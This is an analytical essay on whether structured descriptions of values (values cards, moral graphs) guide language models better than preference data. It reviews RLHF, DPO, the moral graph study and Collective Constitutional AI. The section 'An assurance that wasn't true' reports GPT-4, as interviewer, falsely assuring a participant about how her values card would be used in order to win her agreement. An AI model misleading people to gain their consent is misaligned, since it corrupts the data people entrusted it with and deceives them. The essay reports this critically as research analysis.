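# Testing whether structured descriptions of values guide AI models better than preference data

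## What is being compared, and what would count as doing better

Preference data records which of two or more answers from an AI model a person preferred, usually without the reason. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT use it to tune a language model that has already learned to continue text, because a model that only continues text makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and some calendar facts, whereas a tuned model stops after a two-sentence answer. The best-known tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert credits with the success of ChatGPT.

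Some researchers argue that preference data, which records people's choices between two answers, is a poor stand-in for what those people care about. They think a model would behave better if developers gave it a structured description of people's values, written in a fixed format that says what each value consists of and when it applies. Experiments could in principle settle this, but in practice their results are hard to interpret because the two approaches tend to differ in several ways at once, and several of the best-known comparisons don't include preference data at all.

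### From a choice to a trained model

A rater sees a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks one. To make such picks usable in training, developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for any prompt and answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links the numbers to the picks:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

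Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half that the rater chooses A. A one-point lead for A raises this to about 0.73, and a two-point lead to about 0.88. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. The reward model is trained to make the raters' recorded choices likely, with a penalty for each pair equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. If A leads by one point, the penalty is about 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely while keeping the language model close to its starting point.

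Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the algebra behind it. For any tuned model, one can calculate the reward that would have produced it. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, that reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability for an answer to the starting model's. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the prompt term cancels. The developer can put the rest into the formula and train the language model directly on the pairs.

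Either way, the rater's whole judgment is reduced to one number, and some of what that number reflects has little to do with values. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a paper on a rhetorical habit in research writing, reports that raters reward longer answers, lists, bold text, emojis and agreement with the user's views. Much of the measured gain from preference training is due to length. The rater may also be an AI. According to the same paper, two widely used open datasets, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, use AI judges of GPT-4's class, while the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets use people. If AI-judged pairs did poorly, that would be weak evidence about how well human choices can work.

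When many raters disagree, pooling their preferences produces a fitted score that blends them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the blend depends on whom the developer sampled and how the training formula weighs them. There is no neutral "human preference" for the score to recover. DPO has the same problem.

### Preferences, plain text and thick models

The critics made their fullest statement in December 2025 in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the ways of representing what people want into three families. Preference models take a ranking of outcomes as given. They include RLHF and DPO, as well as kidney exchanges, school-choice schemes and recommender systems that optimize for engagement. "Values as text" covers written statements with no commitment to what a value is. Examples include constitutions, which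 are lists of written principles that developers use to judge or train a model, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The paper advocates the third family, "thick models of value", or structured value representations. These restrict what can count as a value without saying which values anyone should hold. *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's announcement that accompanied the paper, compares this to the way grammar gives structure to a language.

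Proponents of structured descriptions mainly object that preference rankings don't separate people's values from the other influences on their choices. The data look the same whether someone puts career ahead of relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. They also object to plain-text descriptions of values, using the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model whose constitution tells it to be helpful could hand over the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the concepts, and the word "helpful" doesn't determine which it should do.

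A thick model should do better in three ways. It should resist distortion by distinguishing values from tastes, fads and addictions, and a considered change of mind from the effects of manipulation. It should handle the values and norms that people hold as a group. And it should generalise, using the reasons behind a value to guide decisions in situations nobody had in mind when stating it. The paper leaves the design open but names four ways to provide the necessary structure: restrict the subject or format of a value, tie it to an actual social practice, test it for some uncontroversial kind of fitness, or accept it only as an improvement on another value.

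Edelman and colleagues compare the three families in a table, which lists "still mostly theoretical" and "few existing implementations" among the problems of thick models. The table also compares failures of the older families (users stuck scrolling, moderation systems that ban minority users for reclaiming slurs) with the behaviour they hope to see from thick models. That comparison is normal in a position paper, but it isn't evidence about which family works better.

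### One parent's question in four forms

The most developed implementation is Moral Graph Elicitation, an interview and voting process within a wider project called Democratic Fine-Tuning. Three of the same people, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, present it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Participants could choose among three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a parent says that their ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer, and asks how to make him behave.

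A preference pair records the exact wording of two answers and which one a rater chose, and it concerns behaviour that the model can actually produce. It does not record the rater's reason. Suppose someone asks a model how to get a boy to do his homework. One answer proposes fixed computer hours and a small reward for each finished worksheet. The other proposes finding out what he does at the computer and building the homework around it. A rater who picks the second may care about curiosity, dislike paying children to work, or prefer it because it is shorter. The pair also doesn't show when the rater would choose differently, for example if the boy had a test the next morning.

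Klingefjord and colleagues quote a constitutional principle from Collective Constitutional AI, a process that turns public votes on statements into a constitution and trains a model on it: "The AI should promote self motivation and positive reinforcements." Anyone can read this principle and argue with it, and it covers far more cases than one preference pair does. But it supports both answers, since a reward for each worksheet is positive reinforcement and following the boy's interests promotes self-motivation.

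A values card has a title, a short summary and a list of things a person attends to when choosing by that value. Klingefjord and colleagues call the listed items attentional policies, and they include only those that the person regards as part of living well. In their example of choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a close friend, the card includes whether the place allows the intimacy the friendship needs, but not whether it is open, because that matters only as a means. In their parenting example, one card, "Inspiring Discipline", lists examples of discipline, strategies for instilling it, role models, and the sense of achievement that disciplined action brings. Another, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions.

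Cards show how the two answers differ, since one suits discipline and the other curiosity. A card records the reason for a preference and much of what to look for in an answer. It doesn't record which actual answer was preferred, so an annotator or another model still has to judge which one fits the card better. A card may also contain instructions that a model can't follow. For example, a chatbot that reads typed text can't check whether someone's eyes light up.

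The last form is an edge in a moral graph, the network of cards that participants' judgments link together. An edge marks one value as wiser than another in a stated context, here "When motivation is an issue". A value is wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context, because it clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it with other concerns. GPT-4 wrote a story about a person who pushed through routines until exhausted, then spent hours absorbed in reading about astronomy and concluded that curiosity was the better way to achieve things. Participants were asked whether the person had become wiser, and could answer yes, no or not sure. A majority of yes votes creates the edge.

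Unlike the pair, the principle and the card, the edge records both a context and a priority. The graph can also leave two values unranked, as when participants judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment to be wiser. But the edge omits the minority who still think discipline is wiser, and participants vote on a story that argues for one side, a weakness Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge when they list model bias among their limitations. An edge is also itself a pairwise comparison, though of values rather than the answers that RLHF raters compare.

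### Four stages, and why a result at one doesn't carry to the next

Klingefjord and colleagues divide the work into eliciting values, reconciling them and training a model, and they leave the training to future work. Splitting the first part into elicitation and representation is helpful. Elicitation is the procedure that collects values or preferences from people, such as a click, an interview or a vote. Representation is the format that holds the result, such as a preference pair, a principle or a values card. Aggregation combines what many people supplied, and training changes the model.

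A good interview can produce a card that doesn't quite match the values of the person interviewed. In the moral graph study, GPT-4 drafted each card from the conversation. If an earlier participant's card looked the same, the participant saw that one instead and said how well it fitted. So whether participants were satisfied with the conversation is a separate question from whether their cards were accurate. The interview can also be separated from the card format, since researchers could interview raters before they choose between responses.

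Even if the cards are accurate, the result also depends on how they are aggregated. Klingefjord and colleagues rank cards with PageRank, which scores web pages by the links pointing to them, and at least one card rose under PageRank but fell under a simple vote count.

The formats converge again in training. Klingefjord and colleagues sketch two ways of using a moral graph. In one, annotators or a language model rate answers by how well they follow the top-ranked card for the context. In the other, a developer generates an answer for each card, orders the answers by the cards' positions in the graph and trains a reward model on that ordering. A constitution is used similarly, with a language model reading the principles and producing synthetic comparisons from them. By the last stage, then, structured values and preference data can both be used to train a reward model, and the approaches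 can differ only in where the comparisons came from.

Reward models have their own failings, whatever the source of the comparisons. A reward model is a proxy, and according to the literature reviewed in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, training hard against it eventually lowers the quality it was supposed to measure. Reward models also inherit biases from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined ten leading reward models and found that those built on Llama favoured words related to agency and authority, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to communion (roughly, warmth towards others) and sanctity. Using a reward model to train on a moral graph would presumably introduce some of the same biases.

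Participants' approval of a moral graph is therefore evidence about elicitation and aggregation. It doesn't show how a trained model would behave. Klingefjord and colleagues compared their process with an online vote on statements, so even their favourable results are a comparison between two kinds of written values.

### Adding reasons to preference data

Raters can give reasons for their choices even when the Bradley-Terry formula is used, and defenders of preference data can point to work that has tried this. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) adds a written rationale to each pair explaining why one answer is better, and reports better performance and more efficient use of data than training without the rationales.

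*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) builds reasons into the reward model. Raters watched pairs of simulated robot journeys, picked one and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model had to predict both the pick and the ticks. Its training penalty was the sum of the usual preference term, 0.2 times a term for wrongly predicted reasons, and a small term that kept the scores smooth. The idea is neat, but the evidence is thin because it rests on only 350 comparisons. In the main results, the share of journeys completed safely rose from 67.5 to 77.5 percent, but the baseline was a robot that had no human feedback, so the gain can't show what the reasons added to the choices alone.

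A small pilot in *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds* (2025) asked 100 people to answer 30 opinion questions and explain their first nine answers in any way they liked. GPT-4 then predicted the other 21. Its predictions improved when it had the explanations, which beat every alternative except machine-written rationales built around people's basic beliefs about the world, where the difference was not statistically significant. So reasons help to predict further answers even in free text with no theory of value behind them, though the lack of a clear difference from the structured rationales slightly supports the case for structure.

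Preference data can be enriched in other ways. Lambert describes ranking four to nine answers at a time, and a version of the training formula that accounts for how much better one answer was than the other. Meta used that version for Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Information about values can also be added to data that has already been collected. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) takes pairs from six existing preference datasets and has a language model estimate, for each of 66 values from a constitution, which answer a judge committed to that value would prefer.

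One limit of preference data comes from the ranking format itself. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that rankings can still prevent even roughly optimal results when the data is infinite and free of noise. They find that this mainly affects reasoning skills such as backtracking, and has much less effect on the safety and instruction training where RLHF has done well. They propose human scoring and better algorithms as the remedy. The result is a real objection to rankings, but it gives little support to values cards.

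In response to proposals to improve preference data, Edelman and colleagues argue that anyone who cleans it up needs an outside standard for which choices to discount, and that anyone who decides which comparisons to collect already has some idea of what people value. Both points seem right, but they make the two approaches harder to compare, because they imply that careful preference collection is already partly a values method. If values cards do better than choices recorded without reasons, the most likely explanation is that the cards contain more information. A test of whether the structure itself helps would compare cards with choices accompanied by free-form reasons, both collected from people who spent similar time and had similar help.

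### The measures

"Guides models better" could mean quite different things, and the table lists the main candidates. In every row, structured descriptions of values have to be compared with preference data, because beating a constitution or a public vote would show only that one way of writing values down works better than another.

| Measure | What it is | Would count for structured values | Would count against |
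|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often different people give the same label to the same item, corrected for chance where possible | People agree more about which value applies than about which answer is better | No more agreement, or more only because the values are vague |
| Test-retest stability | How often the same person gives the same answer when asked again later | Stated values hold while preferred answers shift | Cards change between interviews as much as clicks do |
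| Prediction of choices | How well a description of someone's values, or a record of past choices, predicts that person's further choices | The description predicts better from similar effort | Past choices predict as well or better |
| Transfer to new situations | Whether guidance from some situations still works in others | Models tuned on values hold up better on unfamiliar questions | They fall off just as fast |
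| Resistance to manipulation | How far people who want a particular result can shift it | The same effort moves the result less | Slogans and organised groups get through in card form |
| Treatment of minorities | What happens to less common views when a process combines everyone's | Minority values survive in the contexts where they apply | They vanish, as they can in a pooled score |
| Endorsement | People's own statement that a value, a process or a model's behaviour represents them or is fair | People who see both resulting models favour the one tuned on values | People like the process but not the model that comes out |
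| Behavioural fidelity | How closely a trained model's behaviour follows the values its developers gave it | Behaviour tracks the cards more closely than it tracks raters' preferences on fresh examples | The model departs from its cards as often or more |
| Simulatability | How well a person can predict a model's behaviour from a written description of its values | Readers of the cards predict better than people who study sample preference pairs | The cards give readers no advantage |

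Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. Nearly everyone can agree to a value that rules nothing out, so agreement means little until someone checks that the value also separates good answers from bad ones. Fidelity doesn't measure whether the values were any good, since a model could follow "Inspiring Discipline" to the letter and give the parent bad advice. Transfer depends heavily on how different the new case is from the old one. A card from the homework question might apply easily to a daughter who has stopped practising the piano. A child who refuses his prescribed Ritalin, an example from a sample dialogue by Klingefjord and colleagues, is a harder test because the parent's question is partly medical.

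## Interviews about values against an online vote: the moral graph study

In 2023, Edelman introduced Democratic Fine-Tuning as an alternative to Constitutional AI, in which a developer trains a model on written principles, and to simple forms of RLHF. OpenAI funded the first trial, in which Klingefjord and colleagues collected values from 500 Americans and combined them into a moral graph. For comparison, they also ran two online votes on written statements. The trial can't test values cards against preference data because the researchers trained no model and collected no ranked answers. It still merits detail because it is the fullest attempt to collect values in this form, and its approval figures, close to 90 percent, are easy to misread.

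### From a slogan to a card

Prolific, a recruitment site, supplied a sample that matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three chatbot prompts: the parent's question about homework, a question from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, or a request to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The participant wrote down what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they had written.

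Few people think of their values as lists of things they pay attention to, so they tend to begin with a rule, a goal or a slogan. GPT-4 had instructions for getting from these to a list. It could ask what good thing a rule protected, or what the participant pays attention to when choosing by it. If the participant had no answer, it could ask about a time when they had lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it. It also checked that the items on the list mattered to the participant for their own sake. Another prompt then turned the list into a card, which the participant could edit. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 percent of participants got a card, and that the whole process took a median of 15 minutes.

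The system also used GPT-4 to identify when two people held the same value. It searched for earlier cards with a similar meaning, then prompted GPT-4 to check whether any of them matched the new one. Under the strict written criteria, two cards matched only if people told to follow either card would pay attention to exactly the same things, and the people behind both cards would be willing to treat any difference as an oversight. When Klingefjord and colleagues later checked the merged cards with participants, 95 percent said that the shared card represented them well.

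Even with that test, about 485 people ended up with 85 cards, or nearly six people to a card. This is surprising, because Klingefjord and colleagues also show how finely values can differ by splitting honesty into three cards: one about doubt and evidence, one about choosing words that won't mislead, and one about the bodily sense of speaking truthfully. Perhaps people's values converge once they get past slogans, as the researchers believe. But GPT-4 may also have steered different people towards similar cards, and someone who reads a well-written card about roughly the right thing has little reason to object. Repeating the interviews with a different language model would help test this, since they should produce a similar set of cards if the convergence comes from the participants.

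### From cards to a ranking

GPT-4 also chose which cards to compare. It grouped cards that could plausibly be more or less wise versions of one another. For a pair of cards, it described what both were really about, what the second clarified about the first, and how the items on the first card would change. From this it wrote a story about someone who moves from one value to the other. Each participant judged three stories, which the system picked because they were close to the participant's own card.

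According to the paper, an edge is justified if a majority of participants think the person in the story became wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), an earlier report on the same trial, gives a stricter rule. Participants could judge the change to be a gain in wisdom, a loss of wisdom, or a move to an unrelated concern, or they could say they were unsure. The researchers dropped an edge if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were widely scattered. The counts also differ. The report gives 71 candidate edges with enough votes, 2 of which the researchers removed because people disagreed about the direction. The paper gives 100 edges and says the researchers left a conflict unranked about 4 percent of the time.

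On either count, few people voted on each edge. Five hundred participants with three stories each produce at most 1,500 votes. Spread over 100 edges, those votes average 15 per edge, or fewer if some went to pairs that never became edges. If 10 out of 15 people say that a change made someone wiser, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of Americans who would agree runs from about 42 to 85 percent. So a single edge may well not reflect what most Americans think, even if the overall pattern of the graph is sound.

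The stories are a bigger worry, because each one supports a change in only one direction. GPT-4 could presumably write an equally moving story about a dreamy reader who discovers discipline, and if most people approved of that one too, the votes would measure the quality of the writing. In its 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute said a superintelligent AI should be allowed to add edges to the graph only if it cannot produce good-sounding reasons for whatever change it chooses. The same condition seems reasonable for GPT-4.

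To pick the winning cards, the researchers used PageRank, which works out each value's score from the scores of the values that point to it:

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/out(u)

The sum runs over every value u with an edge to v. N is the number of values, out(u) is the number of edges that leave u, and d is usually 0.85. A value with no outgoing edge spreads its score evenly over all values.

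In one chain of three values from the real graph, participants thought that helping people explore their options was wiser than giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and that helping them think critically about the viewpoints was wiser still. Suppose ten people voted for the step from listing to exploring, and six for the step from exploring to critical thinking. A simple vote count would rank exploring first, by ten to six. PageRank would rank critical thinking first, with a score of 0.47, against 0.34 for exploring and 0.18 for listing. Critical thinking scores highest because its one incoming edge comes from exploring, which was itself judged wiser than listing. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to hiring by referral, where you ask everyone for the best person they know and then follow the chain.

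This works only if wisdom judgments carry over from one step to the next. In the example, nobody has compared listing with critical thinking directly, and different people may have voted on the two steps. Someone could agree with each step and still think a plain list is the best answer for a user in a hurry. Klingefjord and colleagues say the assumption seems to hold for one step and needs more research.

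The researchers give one example of the ranking favoring a value common among people with relevant experience. They used a prompt to find 60 conversations in which the participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. These conversations produced 20 values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 percent, or about 13 conversations. Its card rose under PageRank as the researchers added edges, but slipped a little in the vote count. The idea is attractive because nobody had to decide in advance who the experts were. But the evidence is a single card, and a fair test would follow all 20 and compare them with cards from people who had no such experience.

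### What the approval figures cover

At the end, participants rated statements about the process on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as agreement. By that measure, 89.1 percent felt well represented, about 70 percent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 percent said they had gained respect for the other participants. In the 2023 report, 71 percent said the process had clarified their thinking.

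The other headline figure is that 89 percent thought the graph was fair, but the paper describes this result in two ways. According to the main text, participants saw their own card next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89 percent agreed that their value was in a fair position. According to an appendix, people whose value had lost were asked whether they endorsed the winning value over their own, and in 89 percent of cases they did. The appendix refers back to the main text, so this is presumably one result, described loosely the second time. But a person can accept that their value lost fairly without thinking the winner is wiser. The display also included a card ranked below the participant's own, which probably made the loss easier to accept.

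For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two votes on Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Each vote had 300 participants, again representative of the US. One repeated the public vote behind Collective Constitutional AI. It asked people to help pick rules for a chatbot and started from 25 of the original statements. The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the abortion question and started from 25 of the interview participants' opening replies.

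The paper shows the results in a bar chart and says in the text only that the interview process scored higher on every relevant question. How large would a gap have to be to mean something? If 89 percent of 500 people agree in one group and 85 percent of 300 in the other, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.89 × 0.11/500 + 0.85 × 0.15/300) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. A gap of less than about 5 points could then easily be chance. For statements that around 70 percent of people agree with, the threshold is closer to 6.5 points. Higher scores on every question are somewhat more convincing than a higher score on one, but less so than they look, since people who enjoyed the process will tend to rate everything about it highly.

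Even a large gap would be hard to attribute to the cards. Interview participants chose their own topic, while everyone in the second Polis group had to consider abortion. That group should be compared with the interview participants who chose the abortion question, but the 89.1 percent figure covers all three questions. The interview participants also voted on polished cards, whereas the abortion vote began with statements that other people had typed before any interviewer had helped them. Finally, 15 minutes of individual attention may please people regardless of what the interview produces.

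The study's obvious omission is a group that supplies preference data. Klingefjord and colleagues could have asked another 300 people to choose between pairs of answers to the same three questions, perhaps with a short explanation for each choice, and given them the same survey. This would have been cheap relative to the rest of the trial and would have shown whether people feel better represented by their cards than by their choices. Their criticism that RLHF relies on a small set of paid raters is an objection to whom companies hire, and they concede in the same passage that a more legitimate version of RLHF is possible.

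The Meaning Alignment Institute itself warned in 2023 that participants had judged only the process, and that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had consequences some people disliked.

### An assurance that wasn't true

The paper includes one full interview. A language model had rated this participant's opening reply to the abortion question the most ideological. She wrote that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When questioned further, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind, and that when she makes decisions now, she thinks about how others would feel and looks to the Bible.

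GPT-4 showed her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which she had never mentioned, and omits her concern for other people's feelings. The system may have matched her with an earlier participant's card, which would explain both differences. She approved of the card only for Christian users, because she believes other religions are false and didn't want to encourage anyone to follow them.

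GPT-4 replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". She refused again. It then told her the purpose was to learn how ChatGPT should deal with her specifically, and she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The interview ended there, and the card does not include that condition.

What GPT-4 told her was false. The researchers' 2023 report says the project's goal was a single model that would work for everyone. So the participant rejected the card for the use the researchers intended and accepted it for a use that nobody was planning. If her survey answers matched what she told the chatbot, she is one of the 89.1 percent. We can't tell from a single transcript how often this happened, but the researchers picked this one as an example of the process working well. The problem also comes from the interviewer's tendency to seek agreement, which is likely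 to affect other interviews.

Her case is also relevant to the claim that the process resists ideology. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that it is hard to get slogans into the graph, because people have to describe choices they have actually made and what they paid attention to. To test this, they had a language model rate how ideological each opening message was from 1 to 5, and sorted the messages into three groups. They then compared the groups' answers to the question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" Most people in each group said yes, and they found no correlation between ideology and satisfaction.

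This is decent evidence that people who arrive with slogans don't leave feeling that a chatbot has tricked them out of their views, although the transcript suggests an uncomfortable reason for that. It doesn't show that the process is robust, which Klingefjord and colleagues define as hard for a resourceful outsider to sway, because no outsider tried. A process that copied every slogan straight into the graph would also have satisfied its most ideological participants. The researchers limit their claim to well-meaning people who repeat a slogan they haven't thought much about, and exclude anyone who tries to game the interview, alone or with others.

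They add that the graph dilutes ideology further, because "Religious Adherence" lost to a card called "Faith-anchored personal growth", which has ChatGPT consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. That may well be better guidance for a chatbot. It is less clear whether a woman who regards abortion as murder would see the card as a wiser version of her own view. That depends on which description of the 89 percent is right.

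### Cards from other questions

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether a card written for one question is useful for another. Each participant saw six cards, some from their own question and some from the other two, and selected those that would be wise to apply to their own question. They selected cards from their own question 38.2 percent of the time and those from other questions 38.3 percent of the time. The researchers argue that people would have selected only cards written for their own question if the cards didn't generalise.

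The tie is suspiciously close, because even values that carry over well should fit the question that prompted them slightly better than a question about something else. "Inspiring Discipline", for example, is clearly useful to a parent whose son won't do his homework, but much less useful to someone asking about weapons at the Capitol. If people can't tell which question a card came from, the cards may be too general to be much help with any particular question. That can't fully explain the tie, because participants rejected more than 60 percent of the cards they saw, so they were distinguishing between cards, though perhaps only by which values they liked.

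The way the system picked the six cards could also explain the result. It started with 24 cards, half of them the most popular so far and half the newest, and kept the six closest in meaning to the participant's own card. Participants therefore saw a card from another question only if it resembled their own. This filter would have removed most of the cards that didn't transfer, so it could produce a tie even if the typical card transferred badly. Showing people randomly chosen cards from the other questions would have avoided the problem. The result shows only that people accept a value similar to their own regardless of which question it came from, which is a much weaker finding than transfer.

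The remaining evidence is a conversation about the boy who refuses his Ritalin. One of the researchers played the parent, and GPT-4 looked up cards whose contexts matched each stage of the conversation and used them to write its answers. For comparison, the paper shows Anthropic's Claude 2.1 choosing the most relevant principle from its constitution at each stage. When the parent says that she is overwhelmed, Claude picks a principle about supporting life, liberty and personal security, which hardly helps in deciding what to say to her. The cards do look like better instructions, but the two sides used different models and prompts, and the researchers chose the conversation. A fair test would give the same model cards, principles or a set of preferred answers in turn, and have people judge its replies to many questions without knowing which it had been given.

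### The model that followed

At the end of the 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues write that they are fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph and will soon know whether users prefer it. In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal for the next stage, Klingefjord promised an open-source model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. He also wrote that the project could fail if a moral graph had to be bigger than expected before it improved on existing methods.

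A model did appear in 2024. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* describes a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with about eight billion parameters, tuned to answer harmful, emotionally heavy and exploratory questions. It marks parts of its answers with the value behind them. For example, a passage on extreme sports might carry a note about the feeling of being fully alive. A user can then see which consideration is supposed to have shaped which sentence, which no ordinary chatbot offers. (Whether the consideration really did shape the sentence is another matter, since the model may simply have learned to attach plausible notes.)

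However, a language model, not the 500 participants, supplied the values in WiseLLama-8B. For each training question, a chain of prompts had the language model identify the user's situation and what would be worth attending to, in the format of a values card, and then write an answer based on that. WiseLLama-8B therefore relies on the study's theory of what a value is but not on the values collected from the public, so none of the approval figures apply to it.

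The model's training also used preference data, so it isn't a clean alternative to such data. The developers trained it first on example answers and then with DPO, and its online repository, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *wise-llama*, lists a dataset called "wise-data-preferences". They started from the version of Llama that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, partly with people's preferences. Any improvement would therefore be on top of preference training.

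According to its documentation, the model has no accompanying paper. The documentation includes no benchmark scores and no comparison with a model trained on people's choices. The model's makers did ask 78 crowd workers to judge its answers to questions it hadn't seen in training. The makers found the results encouraging, particularly on how interesting and novel the answers were, but far from conclusive. Novelty is also a strange quality to reward in a model that is supposed to follow known values.

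The Meaning Alignment Institute's more recent writing has moved towards the character of models. *Model Integrity and Character*, posted in February 2026, praised Anthropic's new constitution for Claude for spelling out what honesty involves in practice, but criticised it for having no formal account of what counts as a value or how to revise one. The post suggests that training a model to have a stable character could prevent some failures, such as users talking it out of its values with clever prompts, but says this still needs empirical work. The institute appears not to have published a comparison between a model trained on a moral graph and one trained on preference data.

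## Two models trained on two constitutions: Collective Constitutional AI

The moral graph study did not train a model. In 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, trained one on a constitution drawn from rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compares this model with one trained on a constitution that Anthropic's employees had put together. The two models were otherwise trained in the same way, which made this the best-controlled training comparison of its time. However, it compares only two constitutions, since both models learned from preference data and neither learned from a structured value representation.

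### From 38,252 votes to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who broadly matched the population by age, gender, income and geography, but its tools didn't allow matching by race. Participants had to have recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted spam. As a result, they were probably more interested in AI than the country as a whole. Huang and colleagues think the filter did little harm, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than the filter.

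Participants voted on Polis, the platform that Klingefjord and colleagues later used for their comparison groups. After casting 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything it considered irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275 statements. Some of these cuts required judgment. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything.

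The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group that Polis finds among the voters tends to agree. They set the cut-off to match Anthropic's constitution, in which they counted 95 separate ideas, and took public statements from the top of the ranking until they also had 95 ideas. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution.

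The table lists the main choices Huang and colleagues made between the vote and the finished principles. Nearly all of the alternatives come from their paper or Anthropic's own account of the project.

| Choice | What the researchers did | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Cut 1,127 statements to 275, rewriting some | Put more of the borderline statements to the vote |
| Selection | Kept the statements with the most consensus across opinion groups | Kept every statement and used its votes as a weight in training |
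| Cut-off | Stopped at 95 ideas | Matched the number of principles, or set another threshold |
| Duplicates | Merged statements that made the same point | Left them in, so that popular ideas counted for more |
| Wording | Rewrote each statement by hand as "Choose the response that..." | Put the participant's exact words into a fixed template |
| Importance | Treated all principles equally | Given more weight to those people cared about most |
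| Conflicts | Left trade-offs between principles to the model | Asked people which principle should win |

These choices are reasonable, and the researchers are unusually open about them. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the blog post that preceded the paper, reports doubts about removing duplicates, since keeping them would have preserved majority opinion better. Removing them also made the two constitutions differ in emphasis. Anthropic's constitution repeats itself, using the word "harmless" six times, so training on it puts more weight on harmlessness.

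The researchers showed the first voters 21 example statements they had written, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Nine of the 21 remain in the finished constitution, some almost word for word and others merged with similar submissions, and five of those nine are among the seven based on Anthropic's text. This suggests that the examples made a material difference, although the researchers think that unlikely given how many statements the public added.

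Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the two constitutions together and puts their overlap at roughly 50 percent of concepts and values. Its first example of a similar principle, about respecting human rights to freedom and equality, is one of the statements the researchers had adapted from Anthropic's constitution. Participants voted for these statements and might have come up with some of them anyway. But by including them, the researchers probably made the two constitutions more alike than if the public had started from scratch, which would make any difference between the models harder to detect.

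### How the principles reach the model

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two stages of training in Constitutional AI. First, the model revises its own answers in light of excerpts from the constitution and learns from the revisions. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with feedback based on the constitution rather than human labels. For each prompt, a grader model is given two possible answers and one principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These picks help train a reward model, as human raters' picks do in RLHF.

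Huang and colleagues used the constitutions only to make the models harmless, and relied on human feedback to make them helpful. The reward model therefore learned from both sources, and the developers had to decide how much weight to give each. At first they gave the harmlessness data too much, and Anthropic reports that an early model answered "hey" by apologising for its previous inappropriate and harmful responses. The developers then reduced that weight, guided by human evaluations, so people's reactions to the models determined how much influence the constitutions had.

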